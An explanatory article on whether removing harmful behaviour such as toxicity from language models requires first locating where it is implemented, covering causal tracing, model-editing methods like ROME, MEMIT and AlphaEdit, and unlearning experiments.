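# Does removing a harmful behaviour from a language model require knowing where it is implemented?

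## What it means to locate a behaviour and to remove it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Along with grammar and facts, the model learns unwanted behaviours, such as producing insults, slurs, stereotypes and instructions for doing harm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside these networks, can often identify the parts of a model involved in producing toxic text. They disagree about whether knowing those parts helps to remove the behaviour.

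A developer can reduce a harmful behaviour in a language model without finding where it is implemented, whereas a mechanic has to find a leaking valve before replacing it. The developer can gather examples of the wanted behaviour and train the model further on them, which shifts its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) without anyone looking at what those weights do. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. An extra round of training on non-toxic web documents worked in part, lowering the model's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries at a toxic prompt from 0.88 to 0.59. One reason to look inside the model anyway, given by Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, is that removing unwanted content from the weights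 may work better than training the model not to express it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of its starting value and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, so whatever a layer writes to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This possibility matters a good deal for removing a behaviour.

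A layer has two kinds of working part. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head reads from the stream of an earlier token and writes to the stream of the current one. The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each token separately. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output as a weighted sum:

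$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i = \sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here **x** is the incoming residual stream. Each neuron *i* has a key vector **k**ᵢ, which determines what the neuron responds to, and a value vector **v**ᵢ, which it adds to the stream. The function σ turns the match between the stream and the key into an activation *m*ᵢ. GPT-2 medium, which several toxicity experiments study, has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, so it has about 98,000 value vectors.

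After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a vector **e** for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Because each layer only adds to the stream, one neuron's contribution to the logit of a token *w* is roughly *m*ᵢ(**e**_w · **v**ᵢ). The dot product **e**_w · **v**ᵢ depends on the weights and not on the prompt, so researchers can interpret a neuron by listing the tokens it promotes most. Geva and colleagues had graduate students do this for a sample of GPT-2's value vectors. The students could connect 37% of the top tokens with a recognisable concept, against 16% for randomly generated vectors. The labels people give neurons therefore reflect something real, but many neurons are hard to label.

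*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many newer models use gated MLP layers, where an extra weight matrix helps to set each activation, but the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors. The survey also warns that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, because a network's layers represent more features than they have neurons. Switching off a "toxic neuron" may therefore also affect how the model handles unrelated concepts.

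### What counts as toxic

Much of the experimental work uses toxicity as the harmful behaviour, largely because a program can score it easily. That program has usually been Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its makers define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Gehman and colleagues treat its score as a probability and count a text as toxic above 0.5.

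Their test has become standard. They take 100,000 sentences from web pages, give the first half of each to a model as a prompt, and score 25 continuations per prompt for toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. They also report the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes another measure, the toxic fraction, which is the share of all continuations that score as toxic. The choice of measure can make an improvement look larger or smaller. For example, if a model's toxic fraction drops from 10% to 5% on every prompt, its chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 only drops from 93% to 72%.

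The classifier is also imperfect. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that three of its authors rated 100 GPT-2 outputs and agreed with the classifier 80% of the time. Such classifiers rely heavily on swearwords and slurs, and they overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity or uses African American English. An edit that removes swearwords will therefore score well even if the model still expresses contempt in polite language. Comparisons with older results will also soon get harder, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

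### Ways of locating

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) defines localisation as identifying the components of a model responsible for a certain behaviour. "Responsible" means something different in each localisation method.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained one on the last-layer residual stream of GPT-2 medium, using 561,808 comments labelled for toxicity, and it reached 94% accuracy. Because their probe is a direction in the residual stream, they could then search the MLP layers for value vectors that point the same way. A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes "causally disconnected" directions, along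 which activations differ between two prompts although no later component reads them.

Ablation is more direct. Researchers switch a component off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset, and see whether the behaviour disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mildly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

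Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. To find the components that handle a landmark's location, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component handles the difference between the two prompts. The researcher repeats this for each component. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the patch changes only the information about which landmark it is, whereas ablation would disturb everything the component does.

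Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce an insult. Corrupting only one changes nothing, because the other still produces the insult, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Real models contain spares of this kind. Heimersheim and Nanda cite "backup" attention heads that take over only after someone disables the head that normally performs the task, and one study found that such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect.

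Causal tracing is the best-known form of patching. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed it to find where models recall facts, and it takes three runs. In the clean run the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model loses the answer. In the last run the noise stays, but they reset one internal state to its clean value. The tracing effect is the probability that comes back:

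$$\text{Tracing effect} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

In this formula *o* is the true answer, *s*_noise the subject with noise added, *r* the rest of the prompt, and *v* the clean state at token *t* and layer ℓ. In an example from Hase and colleagues, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001; a state that brought it back to 0.5 would have a tracing effect of about 0.5. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. That is a large share for one state in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, which locates only a region, and the result is sensitive to how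 much noise they add.

Patching needs a separate run for each component, which takes a lot of compute when there are many. Gradient attribution estimates the effect of all of them from one forward and one backward pass, by computing how fast the output changes as each activation or weight changes slightly. The estimate can be wrong for large changes, such as switching a neuron off. Meng and colleagues found one such method, integrated gradients, less informative than causal tracing. Other gradient methods are still useful in large models for choosing which components to patch.

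### Four meanings of "where"

Someone who asks where a model's toxicity is could want any of four things:

- **Where the model carries the information** while it processes a prompt. Probes and causal tracing address this, and the answer is a place in the activations, such as a certain layer at a certain token.
- **Which weights store it.** Meng and colleagues treated storage as a separate matter from carrying, and went on to test it by rewriting MLP weights. In an ordinary model nobody knows the true answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, got round this by planting one: they taught a model new material while allowing only a random 10% of its value vectors to change, so they knew where the material had gone.
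- **Which weights fine-tuning changed.** Subtracting the old weights from the new ones settles this exactly.
- **Where an edit works best.** The only way to find out is to try edits in many places and compare.

Tracing may show where a model carries a behaviour without showing where to edit it. Hase and colleagues concluded that these are different questions after finding that tracing barely predicted which edits would succeed. The weights that fine-tuning changes can also be far from the ones that store the behaviour, because training can correct in one layer what another layer still produces.

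### Suppression and erasure

"Remove", like "where", is ambiguous. It can mean suppression, where the behaviour no longer appears in the model's outputs but the parts that produce it remain. It can also mean erasure, where the model has lost what it needs for the behaviour and would have to learn it again.

A model's outputs alone cannot show whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to argue this, dividing a model into a backbone, which builds the hidden states, and a decoder, which turns them into words. A training method can make the decoder insensitive to a piece of knowledge, reducing the amount visible in the outputs to almost nothing. The amount in the hidden states has a lower bound that depends only on the backbone, so it need not change.

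Researchers disagree about what counts as erasure. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, while accepting that light fine-tuning may restore some of it. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), keeps the term "true forgetting" for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set, the examples it should no longer handle. *Position* (2026) would reserve the word "unlearning" for the same standard, and points out that a model that never saw the forget set might still produce some of the unwanted outputs, because the remaining data support them. Eliminating an output is therefore a different goal from matching a model that never saw the forget set. The definition in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* may be good enough for a model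 that people can reach only through prompts. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so only the stricter sense of erasure offers protection.

Three kinds of test help show what a treatment has done. The easiest to run uses held-out and reworded prompts, which the treatment did not train on. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows how much a fixed set of questions can miss. It tested a model that no longer named a fictitious author after unlearning. When given the opening words of the answer, the model completed the sentence with the "forgotten" name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence frame rather than the name.

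Tests for side effects are equally necessary, because a model that outputs only full stops is never toxic but is also useless. Researchers check that the model handles a retain set of examples as it did before, or measure perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. For edits to single facts, Hase and colleagues also test neighbouring facts. For example, an edit that changes a model's answers about Paris should not change its answers about Marseille.

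The relearning test is the most demanding of these. The experimenter trains the treated model briefly and checks whether the behaviour returns. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that supposedly erased knowledge came back even after fine-tuning on unrelated data, and that the network tended to return to its original encoding of that knowledge. This result is informative because the data were unrelated. When the relearning data contain the removed material, recovery alone proves little, because any capable model can learn from examples. The treated model should then be compared with a model that never had the knowledge. If the treated model recovers faster on the same data, the removal left something behind.

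### The random-location control

Suppose a researcher finds some toxic neurons, edits them, and sees toxicity fall. This doesn't show that finding them mattered, because the same edit might have worked anywhere. Hase and colleagues point out that many localisation studies check their findings this way, and that the check doesn't show whether the located component was necessary to the result or the best one to edit. Damage to any large enough part of a network will change its behaviour. Training only a tenth of the weights may also protect a model's other abilities, whichever tenth is chosen.

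The remedy is to repeat the procedure on a randomly chosen part of the same size. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues did this for factual knowledge, and in their experiment the location clearly mattered. They searched neurons in OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, and ablated the 2% whose weights lay closest to the token "CEO". Accuracy at naming chief executives fell to 7%, compared with 87% after they ablated the same number of random neurons. The model with the targeted ablation still scored 100% on national capitals, their check for side effects.

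A good control matches the located neurons in depth as well as number. If the located neurons cluster in late layers and the random ones are scattered through the whole model, a difference in results may reflect only depth. The two edits should also change the weights by similar amounts, and the experimenter should compare them when they have reduced other abilities equally. Lee, Hwang and colleagues, for example, measured forgetting when each model had fallen to 95% of its original general performance. They also drew several random sets.

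### A model with two toxic neurons

An invented example shows how these distinctions interact. A model is choosing between two next tokens, one neutral and one toxic. The neutral token has a logit of 3. The toxic token's logit starts at 0, and neuron A adds 3 to it and neuron B adds 2, making it 5. Softmax then gives the toxic token a probability of 1/(1 + e^(3−5)), or about 0.88.

| Treatment | Toxic token's logit | Its probability | Toxic neurons left |
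|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.88 | A and B |
| Delete A | 2 | 0.27 | B |
| Delete A and B | 0 | 0.05 | none |
| Add an offset of −5 in a later layer | 0 | 0.05 | A and B |
| Undo the offset | 5 | 0.88 | A and B |

Deleting both neurons and adding the offset give exactly the same output on this prompt, but the resulting models differ internally. In the model with the offset, A and B still write to the residual stream, a probe placed before the later layer would still detect toxicity just as easily, and changing one number restores the behaviour.

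A different prompt can expose the difference without changing the weights. Suppose it makes neuron A respond twice as strongly, so that A adds 6. In the model without A and B, the toxic probability stays at 0.05. In the model with the offset, the toxic logit becomes 6 + 2 − 5 = 3, equal to the neutral token's, and the toxic probability rises to 0.50. Lee, Bai and colleagues found a similar arrangement in GPT-2 medium after training against toxicity. The toxic value vectors were still there, but the model had learned an offset that acts before the toxic neurons and keeps them from activating, instead of cancelling their output.

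The result of the random-location control depends on the kind of edit. For deletion, removing A and B works far better than the control, because removing two neurons that write nothing towards either token leaves the probability at 0.88. For the offset, location hardly matters, because any later layer that can write to the stream could add the −5, or ten layers could add −0.5 each, and whoever trained them would not need to know that A and B exist.

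## The case for locating before removing

Researchers who favour locating a behaviour before removing it suspect that much safety training leaves the toxic neurons in place and offsets their effect, as in the two-neuron example. Training changes whichever weights lower the loss, and a loss computed from outputs can be just as low when those neurons are offset as when they are deleted. A researcher who knows where the neurons are can delete them.

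This position rests on two arguments. The first is that an edit that changes few weights should leave the model's other abilities intact. The second is that if the edit removes the parts that produce the behaviour, rewording the prompt or briefly retraining the model shouldn't bring the behaviour back. An edit can have one of these advantages without the other. The offset, for example, is a very small change but very easy to undo.

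Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, put the precision argument into practice. They scored each MLP neuron by its contribution to the model's loss on the forget set, then trained only the highest-scoring neurons and the attention layers. On a benchmark of fictitious authors, Llama-2-7B still answered 78% of the retain set exactly, against 72% after the same kind of unlearning without this restriction. It still answered 20% of the forget set, against 10%, so part of the gain may come from forgetting less. On a second benchmark, the restricted version forgot at least as much and retained more. But the main comparison did not include a control that trained randomly chosen neurons.

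The durability argument is more ambitious. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* suggests that, since training can teach a model new things, researchers might find a way to reverse the process for documents that taught it something undesirable. The essay treats this as a problem for mechanistic interpretability but proposes no specific method. The closest thing to a worked-out method comes from research on factual knowledge in language models.

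### Rewriting one fact

Most later locate-then-edit work builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method. Meng and colleagues had traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL to the middle layers at the subject's last token. Restoring the outputs of MLP layers there recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the lost probability, compared with 1.6 for attention. They hypothesized that a middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs what the model remembers about it, and they used ROME to test this by trying to rewrite a remembered fact.

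ROME treats the second weight matrix of one MLP layer, *W*, as a store of key–value pairs. "Key" and "value" now refer to the whole layer and not to one neuron: the key is the list of all the layer's activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the layer's whole output. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method needs two vectors. It gets the key *k*\* by running the model on "Space Needle" after 50 random scraps of text and averaging the activations. It gets the new value *v*\* by searching for an output that makes the model predict "Paris", while a penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was. It then changes the weights in one step:

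$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

*v*\* − *Wk*\* is the difference between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The vector *C*⁻¹*k*\* determines which inputs trigger the change. *C* records how the layer's activations vary together over a sample of Wikipedia text, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the change for patterns that ordinary text uses heavily. The denominator scales the update so that the new matrix maps *k*\* to exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output changes by Λ times (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*, so it barely changes for a subject whose key barely overlaps with the Space Needle's. The added matrix is "rank one", meaning it is the product of one column and one row, so it can only move the output along the direction Λ, whatever the input.

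The test used CounterFact, a set of 21,919 facts that the same researchers compiled, each paired with a false replacement. An edit succeeds if the model then assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on essentially all the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On neighbouring facts, the model assigned the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded on 87.9% of paraphrases but reduced the figure for neighbouring facts to 40.4%.

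These numbers support the precision argument less directly than they seem to, because the fine-tuning baseline also changed only one layer. The comparison therefore mostly shows the effect of the form of the update. To test the effect of location, Meng and colleagues ran the edit at different layers and tokens, and it worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. ROME uses one preset layer for every fact, which is layer 6 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model. The original claim was therefore about a region of the model, and Hase and colleagues later questioned whether tracing shows where to edit at all.

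ROME has further problems as a removal method. It overwrites an answer rather than erasing it. It also works in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name the Space Needle as Seattle's iconic landmark. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* objects that causal tracing finds the most salient place where a model encodes a fact but misses the other places over which its influence is spread. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one shape of the change can reveal the edited layer, which is a problem if the edit is supposed to be hard to undo. However, Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store facts.

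### From one fact to thousands

Harmful behaviour is unlikely to consist of a single fact, so it matters whether the method can make many edits. In GPT-J, ROME worked up to about ten edits and had begun to degrade by 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and spreads the change roughly equally over a range of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). After 10,000 edits, MEMIT succeeded on 98.9% of them and on 88.6% of paraphrases, while the score on neighbouring facts fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME scored 50% on all three measures, which is chance level because each measure tests which of two answers the model prefers.

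The researchers were optimistic about this result and asked whether methods based on interpretability might become a common alternative to "traditional opaque fine-tuning approaches". But they made those 10,000 edits in one batch, and damage builds up when edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that with both ROME and MEMIT, the model gradually loses earlier edits and then breaks, although MEMIT lasts longer.

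Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this. The two updates look much alike:

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^{\top}\left(K_pK_p^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top} + K_0K_0^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1}$$

*K*₁ holds the keys of the new facts, *K*ₚ those of earlier edits and *K*₀ those of knowledge to preserve, which both methods estimate from about 100,000 Wikipedia facts. *R* is the gap between wanted and current outputs, as in ROME. MEMIT trades off preserving old knowledge against storing new facts, so a large enough batch of new facts can override the old knowledge. AlphaEdit inserts a projection *P* that confines the change to directions the preserved keys hardly use, so even a large change has almost no effect on the outputs for those keys. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama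 3, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited facts and MEMIT on 65.7%. The score on neighbouring facts still fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit, so protecting a sample of Wikipedia facts does not protect everything close to an edit.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original paper's success rates at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, the success rate in all four models they tested fell to between 48% and 50%, which is about chance, although GPT-J had mostly recovered by 10,000 edits for reasons they could not establish. The method worked on Qwen2.5-3B but reached only 45% on Gemma-2-2B. They suspect that Gemma's design is responsible, because it rescales an MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which alters the vector that AlphaEdit computes. The edited models also often wrote incoherent text, even where the success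 rates matched the original paper, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the method or its published code was at fault.

Most of the improvement from ROME to AlphaEdit came from better ways of changing the weights, and AlphaEdit kept the existing method of locating where to edit. We can tell from this history that located edits can work well, within limits, but not how much the locating contributed.

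### Where a fact is looked up

The best evidence that localisation helps with removal comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025). They accept the doubts about causal tracing but attribute the problem to that kind of localisation rather than to localisation in general. In their account, a model answers a factual question in two stages. As the model reads an athlete's name, fairly early MLP layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLP layers then extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Tracing measures only how much a component affects the output, and components in both stages affect it, but only the first stage supplies the information. An edit to the extraction stage leaves the sport in the residual stream, and a different question may still draw it out by another route.

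To find the lookup layers for sports, Guo and colleagues trained probes at every layer to predict an athlete's sport and selected the layers where accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For CounterFact, they used path patching, which corrupts a single connection between two components, because the answers don't fall into a few classes that a probe could learn. They first found the components that act directly on the answer, then the MLP layers that feed those components.

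They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts, with one loss term for the new answers, one for facts the model should keep and one for ordinary text. In the first task, they trained the model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In the second, they replaced one sport with golf for everyone who plays it, and in the third they trained the model not to name that sport. The fourth task changed 16 or 64 CounterFact facts together, and the fifth changed 64 in four successive groups. They compared training the lookup layers with training the same number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a gradient-based estimate of activation patching) or at random. They also compared it with training every MLP layer and with training the whole model.

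The main test of how deep an edit went was a multiple-choice question, a format not used in the edit's training. The paper's first version, from 2024, gives exact figures only for Gemma-7B on the sports tasks and Gemma-2-9B on CounterFact. The first three results columns show how often the edited model still picked the old answer, so lower is better. The last column shows its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, after the athlete edit.

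| Weights trained | Basketball removed | 16 athletes edited | 16 CounterFact facts edited | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 11.0% | 10.8% | 29.5% | 61.1% |
| Causal tracing | 84.9% | 94.5% | 48.1% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 76.7% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 61.2% |
| Random components | 82.2% | 87.5% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| All MLP layers | 27.9% | 16.6% | 39.0% | 57.4% |
| Whole model | 19.6% | 15.5% | 41.1% | 57.3% |

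The lookup layers do best in every task, but the tasks are not equally informative. In the basketball task, no athlete in the retain set plays basketball, so a model could do well by avoiding the word "basketball". In the athlete task, the random and causal-tracing runs barely worked even on the training prompt, where the models still gave the old answer 88% and 59% of the time, respectively. Their failure on multiple choice is therefore weak evidence about how deeply they removed the fact. CounterFact gives the fairest comparison, because all six runs eliminated the old answer in its original wording. On multiple choice, the models still gave the old answer 65% of the time after training random components and 30% after training the lookup layers, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The lookup layers' lead over training all MLP layers is smaller, at 9.5 points, or about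 one and a half of the 16 facts.

The published version averages over three models and also edits sets of 64. Editing the lookup layers beat the other two methods in the main comparison, causal tracing and whole-model training, by more than 40 points on multiple-choice questions about an athlete's new sport. Most of the methods performed about equally when the task was to replace a whole sport with golf.

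The side effects differed from what the precision argument predicts. On CounterFact, the random edit kept 97.9% of the facts it was meant to leave alone, the lookup edit 96.5% and whole-model training 92.0%. The random edit also did slightly better than the lookup edit on neighbouring facts, at 75.7% against 73.3%. Training fewer weights seems to have protected the rest of the model, with little difference depending on which weights were trained. Choosing the right location did help the edit carry over to new questions.

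To test durability, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63% of the old answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so 20% is not evidence that the knowledge remained. However, the appendix describes random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model as "competitive" with the lookup layers on this test. Editing the lookup layers was therefore much more durable than editing guided by causal tracing, but only slightly more durable than editing a random place. The CounterFact edits don't help compare locations, because no model relearned more than 7%, whichever weights were edited.

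Two other attempts to recover the old facts gave similar results. Probes on the early layers identified the athletes' true sports almost perfectly after tracing-based edits, and least accurately after lookup edits. This test somewhat favours lookup edits, because Guo and colleagues had chosen the lookup layers by where a probe's accuracy rises. They also tried adding soft prompts, which are vectors optimised to draw out an answer, to the end of the question. These mostly failed against every edit, though in Gemma-2-9B they recovered over 60% of the old sports after tracing-based edits, compared with under 40% after editing the lookup layers, all MLP layers or the whole model.

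The paper's central claim, that the kind of localisation matters, holds up fairly well. Tracing sometimes did worse than choosing at random, so poor localisation can be worse than none. The explanation is less secure, because causal tracing did not strongly prefer extraction components. When the researchers let each method pick about six million CounterFact weights to switch off, causal tracing switched off 0.15% of the extraction MLPs, 0.11% of the extraction heads and 0.13% of the lookup layers.

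In the editing tasks, the random control was also at a disadvantage because it used a learning rate tuned for a different set of weights. Guo and colleagues report that the best rate depends heavily on which weights they train, but they tuned it only for the lookup layers, the weights chosen by causal tracing, and the whole model.

The result also may not generalise. Researchers had to identify the lookup layers by hand for each dataset, and the sports method needs a behaviour that falls into a few known classes. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the facts are simple pairings of a subject with an answer. In later work, *LACUNA* (2026) finds that unlearning resists relearning better when it targets a known storage site, while Lee, Hwang and colleagues doubt that confining an update to the right weights by itself indicates effective removal. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats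 evidence about location as one input when choosing which weights to update.

### From facts to harmful behaviour

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) applies the same reasoning to harm. It argues that supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, hardly change the regions that produce toxic text and instead shift the activations flowing into them, much like the offset in the two-neuron example. Its method, DINM, looks for the toxic region and changes the weights there, using a single example and a few training steps. Choosing the layer at random worked less well. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) also contrasts suppressing toxic parameters with permanently changing them, and warns that such edits need careful checks on harmless tasks.

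The analogy between harmful behaviour and facts is natural, but it depends on similarities that nobody has established. In this analogy, toxic neurons write something to the residual stream, later layers turn it into words, and the place to intervene is where it first enters the stream.

ROME reads its key from the last token of a fact's subject, and an insult has no obvious equivalent of a subject. When *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, it used the last token of the phrase describing the action instead, and it edited the software's default layer without tracing. The location therefore came from work on facts, and nobody checked that moral judgements are in the same place. A fact also has one answer to replace, whereas a toxic continuation has many acceptable alternatives. The ROME and MEMIT papers both limit their claims accordingly. The MEMIT paper says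 that its picture of knowledge leaves out linguistic and procedural knowledge, and producing abuse plausibly draws on both.

The lookup argument also requires a stage that supplies the harmful content and does little else. Such a stage is plausible for recalling which sport an athlete plays, because the pairing is arbitrary and the model has to memorise it. Toxicity is harder to isolate, because a model that has to recognise insults, whether to decline to repeat them or to moderate a forum, needs much of the same information as one that writes them. Removing that information at its source could therefore make the model worse at behaving well.

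Even memorised material varies in how easily it can be removed. Cheng, Chen and colleagues, in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, observe that the same procedure reliably erases some examples and leaves others in place. They attribute part of the difference to the circuits that hold each example, and propose using those circuits to score each example's difficulty before unlearning begins. Using a map of the circuits to predict difficulty is more modest than using it to guide the edit, and it doesn't require the behaviour to have a single location.

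Finally, if a harmful behaviour consists of thousands of separate associations, removing it one edit at a time runs into the limits that Suresh and Hariharan found. They also tested their edited models on XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B, the best of the four models at telling the two apart, held steady until about 5,000 edits and then declined sharply, even though none of the edits concerned safety.

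## The case that removal needs no location

The opposing argument starts from the residual stream, where a late layer can cancel what an early one wrote, and an early layer can change what later ones receive. A behaviour may arise in one place, but a developer can change it from many others, so they need not intervene where it arises.

Two experiments directly support this position. One compares tracing with editing for each fact, and the other edits randomly chosen attention heads. Research on self-repair, in which the rest of a network makes up for a deleted part, gives another reason to doubt that deleting a located part will remove a behaviour.

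### Tracing a fact and then editing it

Meng and colleagues compared causal tracing with editing only on average, over many facts, and found roughly the same layers with both. Because averages can match even when the results for individual facts differ, Hase and colleagues traced and edited the same facts one at a time. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit.

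If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better on facts that trace strongly to that layer. To test this, they ran ROME at nine layers between the first and the last (layer 28), and measured how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability each edit achieved:

$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

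An edit that raises the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. The tracing effect is rescaled similarly, so that 1 means restoring a layer's clean states brings back all the lost probability.

At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. Facts that traced strongly to layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score across all facts and layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

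The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Much of the variance probably comes from the last layer's failure, which left little for tracing to explain. Other results from the same experiments left more variance unexplained, but tracing still added little. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variance and tracing added 0.2 percentage points. When they scored ROME on paraphrases of the prompt, the choice of layer explained 27.9% and tracing added 2.4 points.

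They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and with a form of ablation in place of tracing. One objection is that a fact might be spread so widely that every edit hits part of it. To address this, they picked out the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added only 0.2 points for those as well.

### Erasing, amplifying and forcing a fact

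Inserting a false answer may be a poor test of whether location matters for removal, because a new answer can go anywhere in the model, while an old one has to be removed from where it is stored. Hase and colleagues therefore tried five versions of the task with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer and fine-tuning five layers. The table describes each version using their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and gives ranges across the four methods.

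| Version | Aim of the edit | Variance in rewrite score explained by layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
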